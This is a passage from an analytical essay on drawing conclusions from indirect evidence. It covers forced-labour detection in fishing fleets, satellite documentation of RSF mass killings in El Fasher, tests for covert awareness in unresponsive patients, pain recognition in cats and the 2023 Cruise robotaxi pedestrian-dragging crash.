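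A trade ban needs much stronger evidence. The United States bans imports of seafood produced by enslaved people under a 2016 law, so flagging a ship for forced labour could have large commercial effects. If wrongly banning a ship's catch is as bad as missing a real case, a ban is justified only when the probability of forced labour exceeds 50%. In the precision table, flagged ships reach that probability only if forced labour occurs in about 11% or more of vessel-years. Nobody knows whether the fleet meets that condition, and it may hold for squid jiggers but not for trawlers. A ban can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. McDonald and colleagues call for severe measures where labour is forced, but where a crew work willingly in abusive conditions, they want the response to improve those conditions. Officials can't determine from a flag which response is right.

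Seafood buyers have options short of a ban. In *Leveraging Data to Detect Potential Human Rights Risks In Seafood Supply Chains*, Adlan, Achi and colleagues describe a project to help companies detect human rights risks among their suppliers. A buyer who asks for crew contracts before renewing an order does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If every buyer quietly drops a suspected ship, the effect is close to a ban, but the owner gets no hearing and the crew gets no help.

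Publishing a ship's name is hard to undo, and the researchers have mostly avoided it. When the first study came out, David Kroodsma of Global Fishing Watch said, "We are not accusing any specific vessels" (Axios, *Space data can be used to spot possible human rights abuses*, 2020). Joo and colleagues removed ships' identities and flag states from their released data. Campaigners have named ships on other grounds. According to Associated Press' *Forced sea labor*, the Financial Transparency Coalition listed 475 vessels suspected of forced labour, based on government reports, media accounts and complaints. Those sources can also be wrong, but an owner can answer a specific allegation much more easily than a score that combines engine power with distance from port.

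The 2026 dataset comes closer to naming offenders, since it gives risk indicators for individual vessels, including their links to ships reported for forced labour. Global Fishing Watch's chief executive, Tony Long, says in the organisation's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) that the indicators "are not evidence of wrongdoing" and should help officials prioritise inspections. That seems a reasonable use if the people who download the data keep to it. Publishing a count of meetings at sea is also fairer than publishing a verdict, because a vessel's owner can check and explain the count.

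## Documenting mass killing by satellite in El Fasher

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. RSF fighters killed civilians in their homes, in hospitals and as they fled. Investigators could not enter the city and communications had largely broken down, so people abroad had to work out what was happening from satellite images, survivors' accounts and videos the fighters posted online.

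The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health did much of this work. Its executive director, Nathaniel Raymond, told British MPs in the House of Commons International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the lab combines very high-resolution satellite images with open-source information, which is publicly available material such as news reports and social media posts. Ship-tracking models infer conditions on deck from a vessel's movements, whereas these images may show the victims themselves. Analysts still had to infer that marks a few pixels long were bodies and that these people had been murdered.

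### How the lab identified bodies

The lab relied on change detection, in which an analyst compares images of the same place on different dates and looks for anything that has appeared, moved or disappeared. The lab's first report came out the day after the city fell. TRT World's *Report reveals evidence RSF committed mass killings in Sudan's Al Fasher* describes the main observations: RSF vehicles were blocking side streets in Daraja Oula, the last neighbourhood where civilians were sheltering, objects the size of human bodies lay near the vehicles, and the earth had turned reddish in at least five places. Earlier images showed neither the objects nor the red patches, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025).

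Savage Minds' *El Fasher One Year Later* quotes the size criterion from a report the lab published a day later. The objects were about 1.3 to 2.0 metres long, as the lab expects for a person of average height lying down. The sharpest commercial satellites record the ground in pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a body is roughly four to seven pixels long and one or two wide. An analyst can't make out a face or a uniform at that scale, and a rolled carpet might look much the same as a body.

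In December the lab published a fuller study. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* reports that the study covered about 700 square kilometres in and around the city. The analysts looked for clusters of body-like objects in images from 26 October to 1 November, then followed each cluster until 28 November. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* gives some of the smaller counts.

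| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Clusters of objects consistent with human remains | 150 |
| Clusters that later changed in size | 108 |
| Clusters among those 108 that disappeared | 57 |
| Reddish discolorations | 38, of which 33 were linked to clusters |
| Clusters with vehicles of the kind the RSF uses nearby | at least 31 |
| Instances of burnt objects | at least 20 |
| Areas of disturbed earth | 8 |

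Some of the red patches later turned brown, as blood does when it oxidises, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher*. Some of the RSF's own posts also showed human remains where the analysts had found clusters. The best match came from a video of fighters executing ten detainees on 31 October beside the berm, an earth wall around the city. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) reports that researchers geolocated the video and found that the location and orientation of the pile of bodies matched a satellite image from the same day.

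### Innocent explanations

Each of these signs can have a cause other than murder. The third column gives the evidence against that other cause.

| Sign | Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of body length | Rubble or dropped belongings | They were absent before the attack, and many later vanished or burned |
| Reddish ground | Red soil or a spilled liquid | It appeared suddenly, turned brown and was mostly next to clusters |
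| Vehicles nearby | Routine patrols in a captured city | Videos and witnesses describe killings by RSF fighters |
| Clusters that disappear | Relatives burying their dead | Cemetery burials stopped after 28 October |
| Disturbed earth | Trenches or building work | At one site, body-like objects were visible before earth covered them |
| Empty markets | Residents had fled, or bombing had closed the markets | Little in the images alone |

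The lab distinguished remains from debris partly by checking what happened to the objects later, since debris did not disappear, burn or end up under earth. This test is sensible, but it gives weaker evidence for the 42 clusters that never changed in size. A bag dropped by a fleeing family could also disappear if a looter took it. Bodies are still a much more likely explanation where a cluster lay on newly red ground outside a hospital.

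The vehicles are limited evidence because the RSF controlled the whole city, so its trucks would have been on the streets whatever had happened there. However, a truck beside a shrinking pile suggests who was removing the pile.

Burials are more informative. TRT World's *New satellite images suggest 'mass graves' in Sudan's Al Fasher* reports that before the city fell, the lab had seen only individual graves, in areas held by either side. Radio Dabanga's *New Yale HRL satellite evidence* describes new individual mounds in civilian cemeteries between 26 and 28 October, and none afterward. If families had been collecting the bodies, at least some should have reached a cemetery.

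The objects and the red ground appear in the same images, so bad light or an analyst's expectations could affect the interpretation of both. The analysts had also seen reports of massacres on social media before they interpreted the images. Videos and testimony help because their errors have other causes. A fighter who films himself shooting prisoners has no obvious reason to invent the bodies, and the account of a survivor who fled to Chad doesn't depend on how the ground looked in a satellite image.

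Even if analysts were certain that an object was a corpse, that would not establish a crime, because a soldier killed in combat and an executed civilian look the same in satellite images. The analysts had to use location, witness accounts and videos to tell them apart. Sudan Tribune's account of the December report lists four patterns among the clusters: people killed while fleeing, people killed house by house, deaths at possible detention sites, and combat deaths inside military facilities.

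The lab also said it could not determine with high confidence that all the earth disturbances were mass graves, and that the images could not be used to estimate how many people had died. Some of the coverage left out the first caveat. Sudan Tribune's headline described the 150 clusters, which were objects lying on the surface, as 150 sites "consistent with mass graves", although the same article mentions only eight areas of disturbed earth.

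### What people did and what software did

People seem to have done nearly all of the interpretation. According to press accounts of the reports, researchers compared the images, identified the clusters, followed them over time and located the videos. None of the accounts mentions an AI model that found bodies. Software mainly measured things larger or simpler than a corpse.

Fire is the easiest case because NASA's satellites measure heat and its software flags pixels much hotter than the ground around them. allAfrica's *Sudan* reports that the lab combined these thermal data with vegetation measurements and high-resolution images to conclude that the RSF had burned at least 41 farming communities near El Fasher between March and June 2024. The heat sensors' pixels are hundreds of metres wide, so they are much better at detecting burning villages than a fire in a hospital yard. They also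 can't distinguish arson from a farmer clearing a field, so analysts needed the high-resolution images to see that houses had burned.

Software also calculates the Normalised Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI), which measures how green the ground is:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Here "near-infrared" and "red" are the amounts of each kind of light the ground reflects. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared strongly, so the index rises as plants grow. Feet, wheels and animals keep plants down, and allAfrica's *Yale Report Reveals El Fasher's Devastation a Year After RSF Takeover* describes how the lab used the index to check whether daily life had stopped. In early 2026, vegetation in the city was 9.02% above the 2019–2023 average.

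Rain is a poor explanation for the increase. A wet year could have the same effect, but rain should fall fairly evenly across one city, and the increase was 13.38% in the south-east and only 2.72% in Daraja Oula, where the remaining residents and most of the RSF's activity were. Soil and drainage may account for some of the difference between these districts. The index shows that people had gone, but not whether they died, fled or were in detention.

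Destroyed buildings are also fairly well suited to automatic detection. A house ten metres square covers about 1,100 pixels in a 30-centimetre image, against about ten for a body, and its ruins will still be there the next day. New graves are harder to detect than destroyed buildings but easier than bodies. Graves in a cemetery have a regular shape and an expected place. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) reports that the lab identified 190 new ones in Al Rahma Cemetery in less than six weeks before the city fell. A pit behind a hospital has no standard shape, and whoever dug it may have been trying to avoid notice.

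The lab does not appear to have published recall or precision for any of these methods in Darfur. Measuring them would require a ground survey, which nobody has been able to carry out.

Because the base rate is so low, people would have to check a body detector's results. The 700 square kilometres contain 7 million squares that are ten metres on a side. If each of the 150 clusters fills one square, a program that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand other squares would raise about 7,150 alarms, of which about 2% would be real. Analysts could look at 7,150 squares far more easily than at 7 million, so even this program might save them weeks.

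### How many people died?

Estimates of the number killed vary widely. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) cites the UN Human Rights Office's estimate of more than 6,000 killed in three days. Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) gives the same UN figure for the first six days, and adds the lab's own estimate that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November. Darfur's governor had put the number at 27,000.

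The different periods these figures cover explain some of the difference between them, and their different sources probably explain most of the rest. In its December report, the lab described objects consistent with human remains "likely in the tens of thousands", then immediately stated that its evidence could not be used to estimate the number of dead. These two statements are hard to reconcile. The later figure of 60,000 also draws on ground reports, UN figures and the work of Sudanese journalists. It must depend heavily on those other sources, because if all 60,000 bodies had lain in the 150 clusters, each cluster would have held 400 on average.

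Graves don't help much with counting the dead. The lab pointed out in November that people who dispose of bodies often stack them in layers, so the size of a pit doesn't show how many bodies it holds. Satellite images also don't show anyone who died indoors.

Another way to estimate deaths is to subtract known survivors from the earlier population, but this overstates the toll when some survivors have not been counted. About 260,000 people were in the city before the assault, and Doctors Without Borders said that only around 10,000 had reached safety in nearby camps, which suggested that nearly everyone else was dead or trapped. By December, the International Organization for Migration had counted 106,000 people displaced from the city, many of whom had gone to places outside those camps. A year after the city fell, the lab said 70,000 people were still missing from both the satellite images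 and aid organisations' records in Tawila, the town where many survivors had gone. Some of them may be prisoners, as Human Rights Watch says thousands of civilians may still be in RSF dungeons.

The safest conclusion is that the images establish large-scale killing and disposal of bodies, and that the death toll is at least in the thousands. The toll could be 60,000, but the satellite evidence alone doesn't support that figure.

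### What the UN investigation confirmed

The UN Human Rights Council ordered an urgent inquiry on 14 November 2025. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the El Fasher area and verified 25 videos. It found that the RSF had committed mass killings, widespread rape and enforced disappearances when it took the city, and that its conduct showed an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. In *Sudan*, Mishra (2026) summarises the finding as "hallmarks of genocide".

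Satellite images and testimony together show that the berm trapped people. The lab had measured more than 31 kilometres of earth walls from above. Survivors told the mission that the barriers had trenches about 2 metres wide and more than 2.5 metres deep, and that people who tried to leave were robbed, detained or shot. Without the testimony, the images might have suggested an ordinary fortification, and the army had built the first part of the berm.

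The evidence of intent came almost entirely from what people heard. Witnesses reported RSF fighters saying, "If we find Zaghawa, we will kill them all." Satellites cannot record speech, but such statements matter because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such. The mission asked whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation for the conduct it had documented.

The mission's findings are only partly independent of the lab's work. The mission drew on around 40 public reports and related materials, and it cites the lab for the length of the berm. Its interviews are independent evidence and support the lab's main conclusion that the RSF killed civilians systematically, but they don't confirm each of the 150 clusters. Sudan's government did not respond to the mission's request to visit El Fasher, and the RSF did not answer the mission's letter, so the investigators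 could not open any graves.

That may get harder with time. The lab reported in October 2026 that a pit containing ash at El Fasher Teaching Hospital had been completely covered with earth by July. It was still requesting access for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has jurisdiction over Darfur. The lab had shared its December findings with the ICC, but no court appears to have ruled on the killings yet.

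### Two years of warnings

The lab had predicted the attack long before it happened. Raymond testified that in July 2023, after RSF killings of Masalit civilians in West Darfur, his team concluded from the pattern of arson that the RSF would eventually encircle El Fasher. He told members of the UN Security Council in a private briefing that they had about four months before the roads dried out enough for RSF pickup trucks. He recommended sending a rapid reaction brigade from the peacekeeping force in South Sudan, but admitted that the members were unlikely to do it.

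In January 2024 the lab turned down further money from the US State Department so that it could issue warnings independently. In its first such public report, on 16 April 2024, the lab identified arson attacks on nine villages and declared that the siege had begun. It issued nearly 70 more reports during the siege. Raymond also counts more than two dozen private briefings to British officials from July 2023 onwards.

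Governments responded mostly with statements. In May 2024 a British MP quoted an American promise of "direct and immediate consequences" for anyone responsible for an offensive on the city (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Security Council demanded an end to the siege on 13 June 2024. The RSF continued it, and in April 2025 killed more than 1,000 people at Zamzam, a nearby displacement camp. In August the lab reported that earth walls were enclosing the population, and in September it warned that civilians had "no safety in staying and no possibility of escape". The UN mission concluded that no party had taken effective measures to protect them.

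Raymond told MPs that Britain had put its relationship with the United Arab Emirates, which he calls the RSF's main military backer, ahead of confronting the threat. The Emirates deny supporting the group. His account rests on his own team's messages, notes and phone records, and he is a party to the dispute. He says some officials in the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention team acted honourably within limits that ministers set.

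The threshold formula from the first section helps to explain how good warnings can fail. It assumed that a correct decision costs nothing, but a well-founded intervention in Darfur would have been expensive. Raymond's own proposal needed aircraft, field hospitals and a new UN mandate. Write p for the probability of a massacre, H for the harm it would do, e for the share of that harm an intervention would prevent, and k for what the intervention costs whether or not the warning is right. Intervening is worthwhile when

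p × e × H > k, which rearranges to p > k / (e × H).

Better satellite evidence raises p, but if a government gives so little weight to deaths in Darfur, or so much to an alliance, that k is larger than e × H, it would not act even if p were 1. A government might also doubt that anything it did would work, which makes e small. That doubt is reasonable for public statements, since the RSF ignored several, but less reasonable for pressure on whoever was supplying the weapons, which Raymond says Britain never seriously tried.

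Officials may have thought p was low in 2023. It is hard to believe they still thought so in September 2025, when the city was walled in and suffering famine. After the city fell, the lab wrote that governments could not "reasonably say that they did not know". ADF Magazine's *Videos Reveal Brutality Unleashed by RSF in El Fasher* (2025) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told an emergency meeting in November that "our wake-up calls were not heeded".

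The images later added to an outcry that led the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, to announce an investigation into his own soldiers. But Human Rights Watch notes that a year later the only government to have sanctioned him was the Biden administration, which had done so before the city fell. In July 2026 UN investigators issued a warning about another Sudanese city, as allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026) reports.

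## Detecting awareness in patients who appear unresponsive

Some people who survive a severe brain injury lie with their eyes open but don't follow any instructions. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman in this condition while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that the two requests raised blood flow in different regions of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

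Investigators in Darfur could compare satellite images with survivors' testimony. But when a patient who appears unresponsive is aware, the only witness to that awareness is the patient, who cannot speak or move on request.

Doctors classify these patients by their behaviour. A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware. A patient in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens her eyes and has cycles of sleep and waking, but shows no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness. Those in the "minus" group may follow a moving object with their eyes but do not obey commands, while those in the "plus" group obey some commands or say intelligible words.

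Researchers use the term "cognitive motor dissociation" when a patient's brain responds to a command but her body does not. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, an international panel of experts preferred the term "covert awareness".

### How the test works

*Detection of brain activation in unresponsive patients with acute brain injury* (Claassen, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 104 unresponsive patients in one intensive care unit. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers alternately told each patient to "keep opening and closing" a hand and to "stop opening and closing" it.

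A brain that merely registers a voice will react to both commands, so the researchers looked for a difference between the two reactions. They trained a classifier on part of each patient's recording and had it sort the rest into "keep moving" and "stop moving" periods. A patient counted as positive if the classifier did better than chance at the usual 5% significance level.

*Brain Activity in 'Unresponsive' Patients May Predict Recovery* (George, 2019) reported that 16 of the 104 patients (15%) were positive, at a median of four days after their injury. Eight of the 16 could follow commands before they left hospital, compared with 23 of the other 88. A year after the injury, 7 of the 16 could look after themselves for at least eight hours at a time, compared with 12 of the 84 negative patients the researchers could follow up.

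Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes the positive patients as over four times more likely to reach this level of independence. That figure matches the odds ratio of 4.6, but the positive patients' probability was about three times as high, at 44% against 14%. The estimate is also very imprecise because there were only 16 positive patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.2 to 17.1.

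In an interview published as *Acute Brain Injury*, the researchers said they did not know whether the patients who tested positive fully understood the instructions. Claassen also warned, in an account from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, that a badly designed test can register artefacts as brain activation. For example, scalp electrodes also pick up electrical signals from twitching muscles.

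### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults between 2006 and 2023, using EEG, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain) or both. Depending on the centre, staff asked patients to imagine playing tennis, to imagine opening and closing a hand, or to try to open and close it. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 responded on at least one brain test.

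| Tests the patient had | Patients | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| EEG only | 101 | 13 (13%) |
| Both | 79 | 36 (46%) |

The table exaggerates how many more patients are found by giving both tests. If fMRI finds 18% of patients and EEG independently finds 13%, at least one test should be positive in about 29% of patients, well below the table's 46%. The patients who had both tests probably differed from the others, or attended centres that found more responses. The share of positive patients ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

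The one-in-four figure covers all 241 patients, including 101 in the minimally conscious "minus" group who already showed signs of awareness, though people often take it to describe only patients whom doctors consider unconscious. Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 were positive, or one in five. The rate also varied widely with the cause of the injury. About 36% of patients with a traumatic brain injury were positive, compared with only 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, mostly through cardiac arrest.

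None of these percentages is a good estimate for hospitals in general, because some families had enrolled their relatives themselves, and patients with older injuries had to survive long enough to reach a research centre.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on this scale since. A smaller study, *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, used a portable device that measures blood oxygen in the brain using light. The device detected activation in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients. Those 8 had higher odds of following commands within a week than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

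### Testing without ground truth

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who responded at the bedside by obeying commands or speaking intelligibly. Only 43 (38%) passed a brain test, so the test missed more than 60% of patients already known to be conscious.

One likely reason is that the test is harder than the bedside examination. Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious* explains that staff repeated the commands for 15 to 30 seconds at a time, over six to eight sessions. The patient has to understand the commands, remember them and keep concentrating throughout. Nicholas Schiff, who co-authored the study, had tried it in the scanner himself and said, "it's hard". Hawkins describes a patient in an earlier fMRI study who failed the test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

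The 38% gives a rough idea of the test's recall. Suppose that recall is the same among patients who cannot move. Write a for the share of them who are aware enough to do the task, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then:

share testing positive = a × r + (1 − a) × f

Bodien and colleagues measured the left-hand side at 25%. With r at 38%, the other figures depend entirely on f:

| If the false positive rate is | Share of patients who are aware | Share of positives who are aware |
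|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 52% | 81% |
| 20% | 27% | 41% |

At a false positive rate of 25%, these results could occur even if none of the patients were aware. Bodien and colleagues argue that false positives are rare, because their statistical criteria were strict and random activity is unlikely to match the commands for minutes at a time. If they are right, well over half of these patients may be aware. But r is a guess, since patients who can move may do better or worse on the test than patients who cannot.

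A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be aware or unaware, and the test's false positive rate is 5%. A positive result raises the probability of awareness from 50% to 88%, while a negative one lowers it only to 39%.

The two brain tests, fMRI and EEG, also agreed barely more than chance would predict. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.02 to 0.04. Patients' awareness may have changed between sessions, or the tests may measure different abilities, but agreement would also be low if many of the positives were false positives. In the first section's example, a second sensor made alarms more reliable because both sensors had to agree. Bodien and colleagues instead counted a patient as positive if either test was positive, which finds more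 aware patients but also includes the false positives from both tests.

A true positive shows that the patient's brain followed a command, but Wang, Xue and Di (2026) stress in *From detection to decision* that this is not direct evidence of what the patient experiences. Still, it's hard to believe that someone could follow instructions for several minutes without being aware of anything, so the greater doubt is whether the patient really followed them.

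### Recordings made without commands

Researchers cannot assemble a group of patients who are certainly unaware, but they can run the analysis on recordings in which nobody gave a command, so that every positive result is false. *Covert Consciousness* (2025), which discusses the limits of these tests, suggested this "ghost response check". Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, which appears to be a preprint. They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and applied them to ordinary hospital recordings from 974 patients, then to recordings from 730 new patients.

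Seven of the ten analyses gave positive results for 0% to 6.9% of the first group. Claassen's method was one of these, with positive results for 6.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second. At those rates, four to seven of 104 patients would test positive by chance, and Claassen's team found 16. The comparison is loose because the patients were different, but it suggests that most of the 16 were real responses.

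The other three analyses did much worse:

| Analysis | Positive without any command | After cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 23.3% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | 13.8% | 14.0% |

The last column covers patients who were comatose about 24 hours after their hearts stopped, when families may soon face a decision about life support.

Each analysis has a different weakness. Goldfine's compares the strength of brain waves at different frequencies, but it treats several estimates from the signal after each command as independent, which overstates the evidence. When Gorenshtein and colleagues treated each command as a single piece of evidence, false positives fell to 0.8% in new patients, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements. The du Bois analysis searches many settings and times for the best result,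 which makes a positive result by chance more likely. Guger's has a low threshold for a positive result, and repeating the test makes false positives more likely. After seven attempts, 63% of patients had at least one positive result.

Bodien and colleagues cite Goldfine's method among those their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, so some of their 60 positives may rest on a similar analysis. Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that their results do not show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive. They worked from published descriptions, and of two attempts to rebuild the du Bois analysis from the same text, the first flagged 26.5% of recordings and the second flagged 96%. This raises a separate concern that a hospital adopting a published test may end up running a different one.

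### Watching the face for small movements

EEG and fMRI require equipment and expertise that few hospitals have. A camera is much cheaper, and it could record movements that some patients may be making in response to commands without anyone noticing. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (Cheng, Swarna and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeeMe, a program that looks for such movements.

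SeeMe follows individual pores on the patient's face, with a resolution of about 0.2 millimetres. After a minute of rest, the patient hears one of three commands through headphones: "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile". The recording repeats the command ten times, 30 to 45 seconds apart. If the relevant part of the face moves enough after at least three of the ten commands, the video counts as positive.

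The team studied 37 comatose patients at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, along with 16 healthy volunteers. They could analyse responses to the eye command in 36 patients but to the mouth commands in only 17, because breathing tubes often hid the mouth. SeeMe detected eye movements in 30 of the 36, while clinicians saw eye-opening in 25. On average, SeeMe detected eye movements 9.1 days after the injury, 4.1 days before clinicians did. It detected them before clinicians in 16 of the 30 patients, on the same day in 11, and later in 3. SeeMe detected mouth movements 8.3 days earlier than clinicians on average, but this figure comes from just seven patients.

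Part of this lead arises because SeeMe needed only a tiny movement near the eyes, whereas clinicians were looking for the eyes to open. Opening the eyes is also weak evidence of awareness, because patients in a vegetative state do it. Obeying a command to smile or stick out one's tongue would be much stronger evidence.

Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to identify, from a patient's facial movements, which command the patient had heard. It was right for 81% of the eye commands, 47% of the smile commands and 37% of the tongue commands. Guessing among three commands would be right about a third of the time, so the tongue result is barely better than chance. These results are some evidence that patients moved their eyes because of what they heard, but little evidence that they understood the difference between the commands to smile and to stick out their tongues.

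Repeated testing could also produce false positives here. The 36 patients had about seven usable eye videos each, and one positive video was enough to count a patient as responsive. If spontaneous twitching had a 5% chance of making any one video positive, about 30% of patients would have a false positive within seven videos. Five patients responded according to SeeMe but never followed a command for clinicians during the study. Three of them recovered consciousness before leaving hospital, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the other two may have been false positives.

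They say that SeeMe's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly identifies) still need validation. Stony Brook Medicine's *Advancing Technology to Detect Consciousness, Promote Recovery in Patients with Brain Injury* describes a plan to test it on 80 more patients, with funding to April 2031.

### What a positive result changes

Pain relief is the simplest case. In 1994 an American task force described patients in a persistent vegetative state as "unaware and insensate", which implied that they could not suffer. A positive test is good evidence against that assumption for the patient tested. Hawkins, who works in palliative care, argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all these patients, whatever the test finds.

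The threshold formula supports her. If leaving an aware patient in pain is nine times as bad as giving the drugs needlessly, a doctor should give them whenever the probability of awareness is above 10%. In the example above, the probability was still 39% after a negative result. However, the drugs can make patients drowsy, which can slow their rehabilitation. They can also hide the responses that the tests are meant to detect, and Cheng's team paused sedation before their sessions when it was safe.

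A positive result may also give a patient a way to communicate. A patient who can imagine tennis on request might use it to mean "yes" and imagine something else to mean "no". She could then tell people whether she is in pain. Consenting to an operation would be much harder, because she would have to understand its risks and alternatives while tiring quickly and answering only yes or no. Hawkins expects few patients to be able to make medical decisions this way, though she thinks being asked could in itself do them good.

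The most serious decisions concern life support. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the family of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, to have her ventilator disconnected, after a neurologist testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. A test that detected awareness would undermine that kind of testimony. It would also indicate a better outlook, though not as good as families may hope. According to Hawkins, about 60% of patients with covert awareness do not regain even partial independence, and 15–30% never regain consciousness.

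The test does not show what the patient would want. Two people with identical brain recordings could want different things. One would want every chance of recovery once doctors knew that she was aware. Another might dread being conscious and unable to move far more than being unconscious, and would see the same result as a reason to stop treatment. Evidence about the patient's life and values can help, such as a written directive, what she told her family, and in a few cases perhaps her own answers.

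Professional guidelines are cautious. Hawkins writes that many societies now recommend routine testing. But according to Gorenshtein and colleagues, the European and American recommendations are weak, and the American one merely allows the tests when bedside findings are ambiguous. British guidance recommends more research before doctors use them routinely. Given the false positive rates of some published analyses, a hospital should know how often its own version of the test gives a positive result when nobody has spoken to the patient.

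### Pain in animals

*Indicators and criteria of consciousness* points out that people can only infer that anyone else is conscious, and that this is harder with unresponsive patients and animals. Unlike some patients, a cat cannot follow an instruction to imagine playing tennis or later report what it felt. Researchers who train programs to recognise pain in animals' faces therefore need another source of labels for their training data.

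Feighelstein, Shimshoni and colleagues (2022), in *Automated recognition of pain in cats*, used images of 29 cats taken before and after spaying, a procedure known to hurt. A neural network that used the whole image and a classifier that used the positions of facial points each distinguished "pain" from "no pain" with about 72% accuracy.

The other source is human judgement. In *Explainable automated pain recognition in cats* (2023), Feighelstein, Henze and colleagues studied 84 pet cats of various breeds at a veterinary hospital in Hanover. Veterinary experts scored each cat's pain using a standard scale and the cat's medical history. The classifier that used facial points matched their assessments 77% of the time, and the neural network 65%.

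The 77% measures agreement with vets, so if vets overlook pain in quiet cats, a program that does the same will score well. Labels based on surgery avoid that problem, but a cat that has just had an operation is also groggy from the anaesthetic and in a strange place. Researchers could photograph cats that have had an anaesthetic for a painless scan, a check similar to the one Gorenshtein's team used. If the program labels those cats as in pain, it has probably learned to recognise the after-effects of the anaesthetic.

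## A driverless car that misread a collision

In the earlier cases, people had time to study the evidence before anyone acted on it. A driverless car acts within fractions of a second, so a misreading can injure someone before anyone can check it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

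Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reviews' timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to provide.

### The accident second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then entered the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

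The table gives times in seconds before or after the Cruise car first touched her. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Time | Event | What the sensors and software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman is on the pavement ahead | Lidar detects her, and the software classifies her as a pedestrian and tracks her |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
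| −4.8 | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera records the impact |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her forward | Continuous tracking fails, and the software recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | The car does not brake |
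| −0.3 | | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | | The software detects "occupied space" ahead and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | The software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | The anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement | The left front wheel spins |
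| 5.8 | | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state", which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

Cruise blacked out much of the sensor analysis before publishing it. The remaining text covers the cameras, lidar and wheel sensors, but it does not appear to describe what the radar registered.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Even drivers who expect a hazard take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point.

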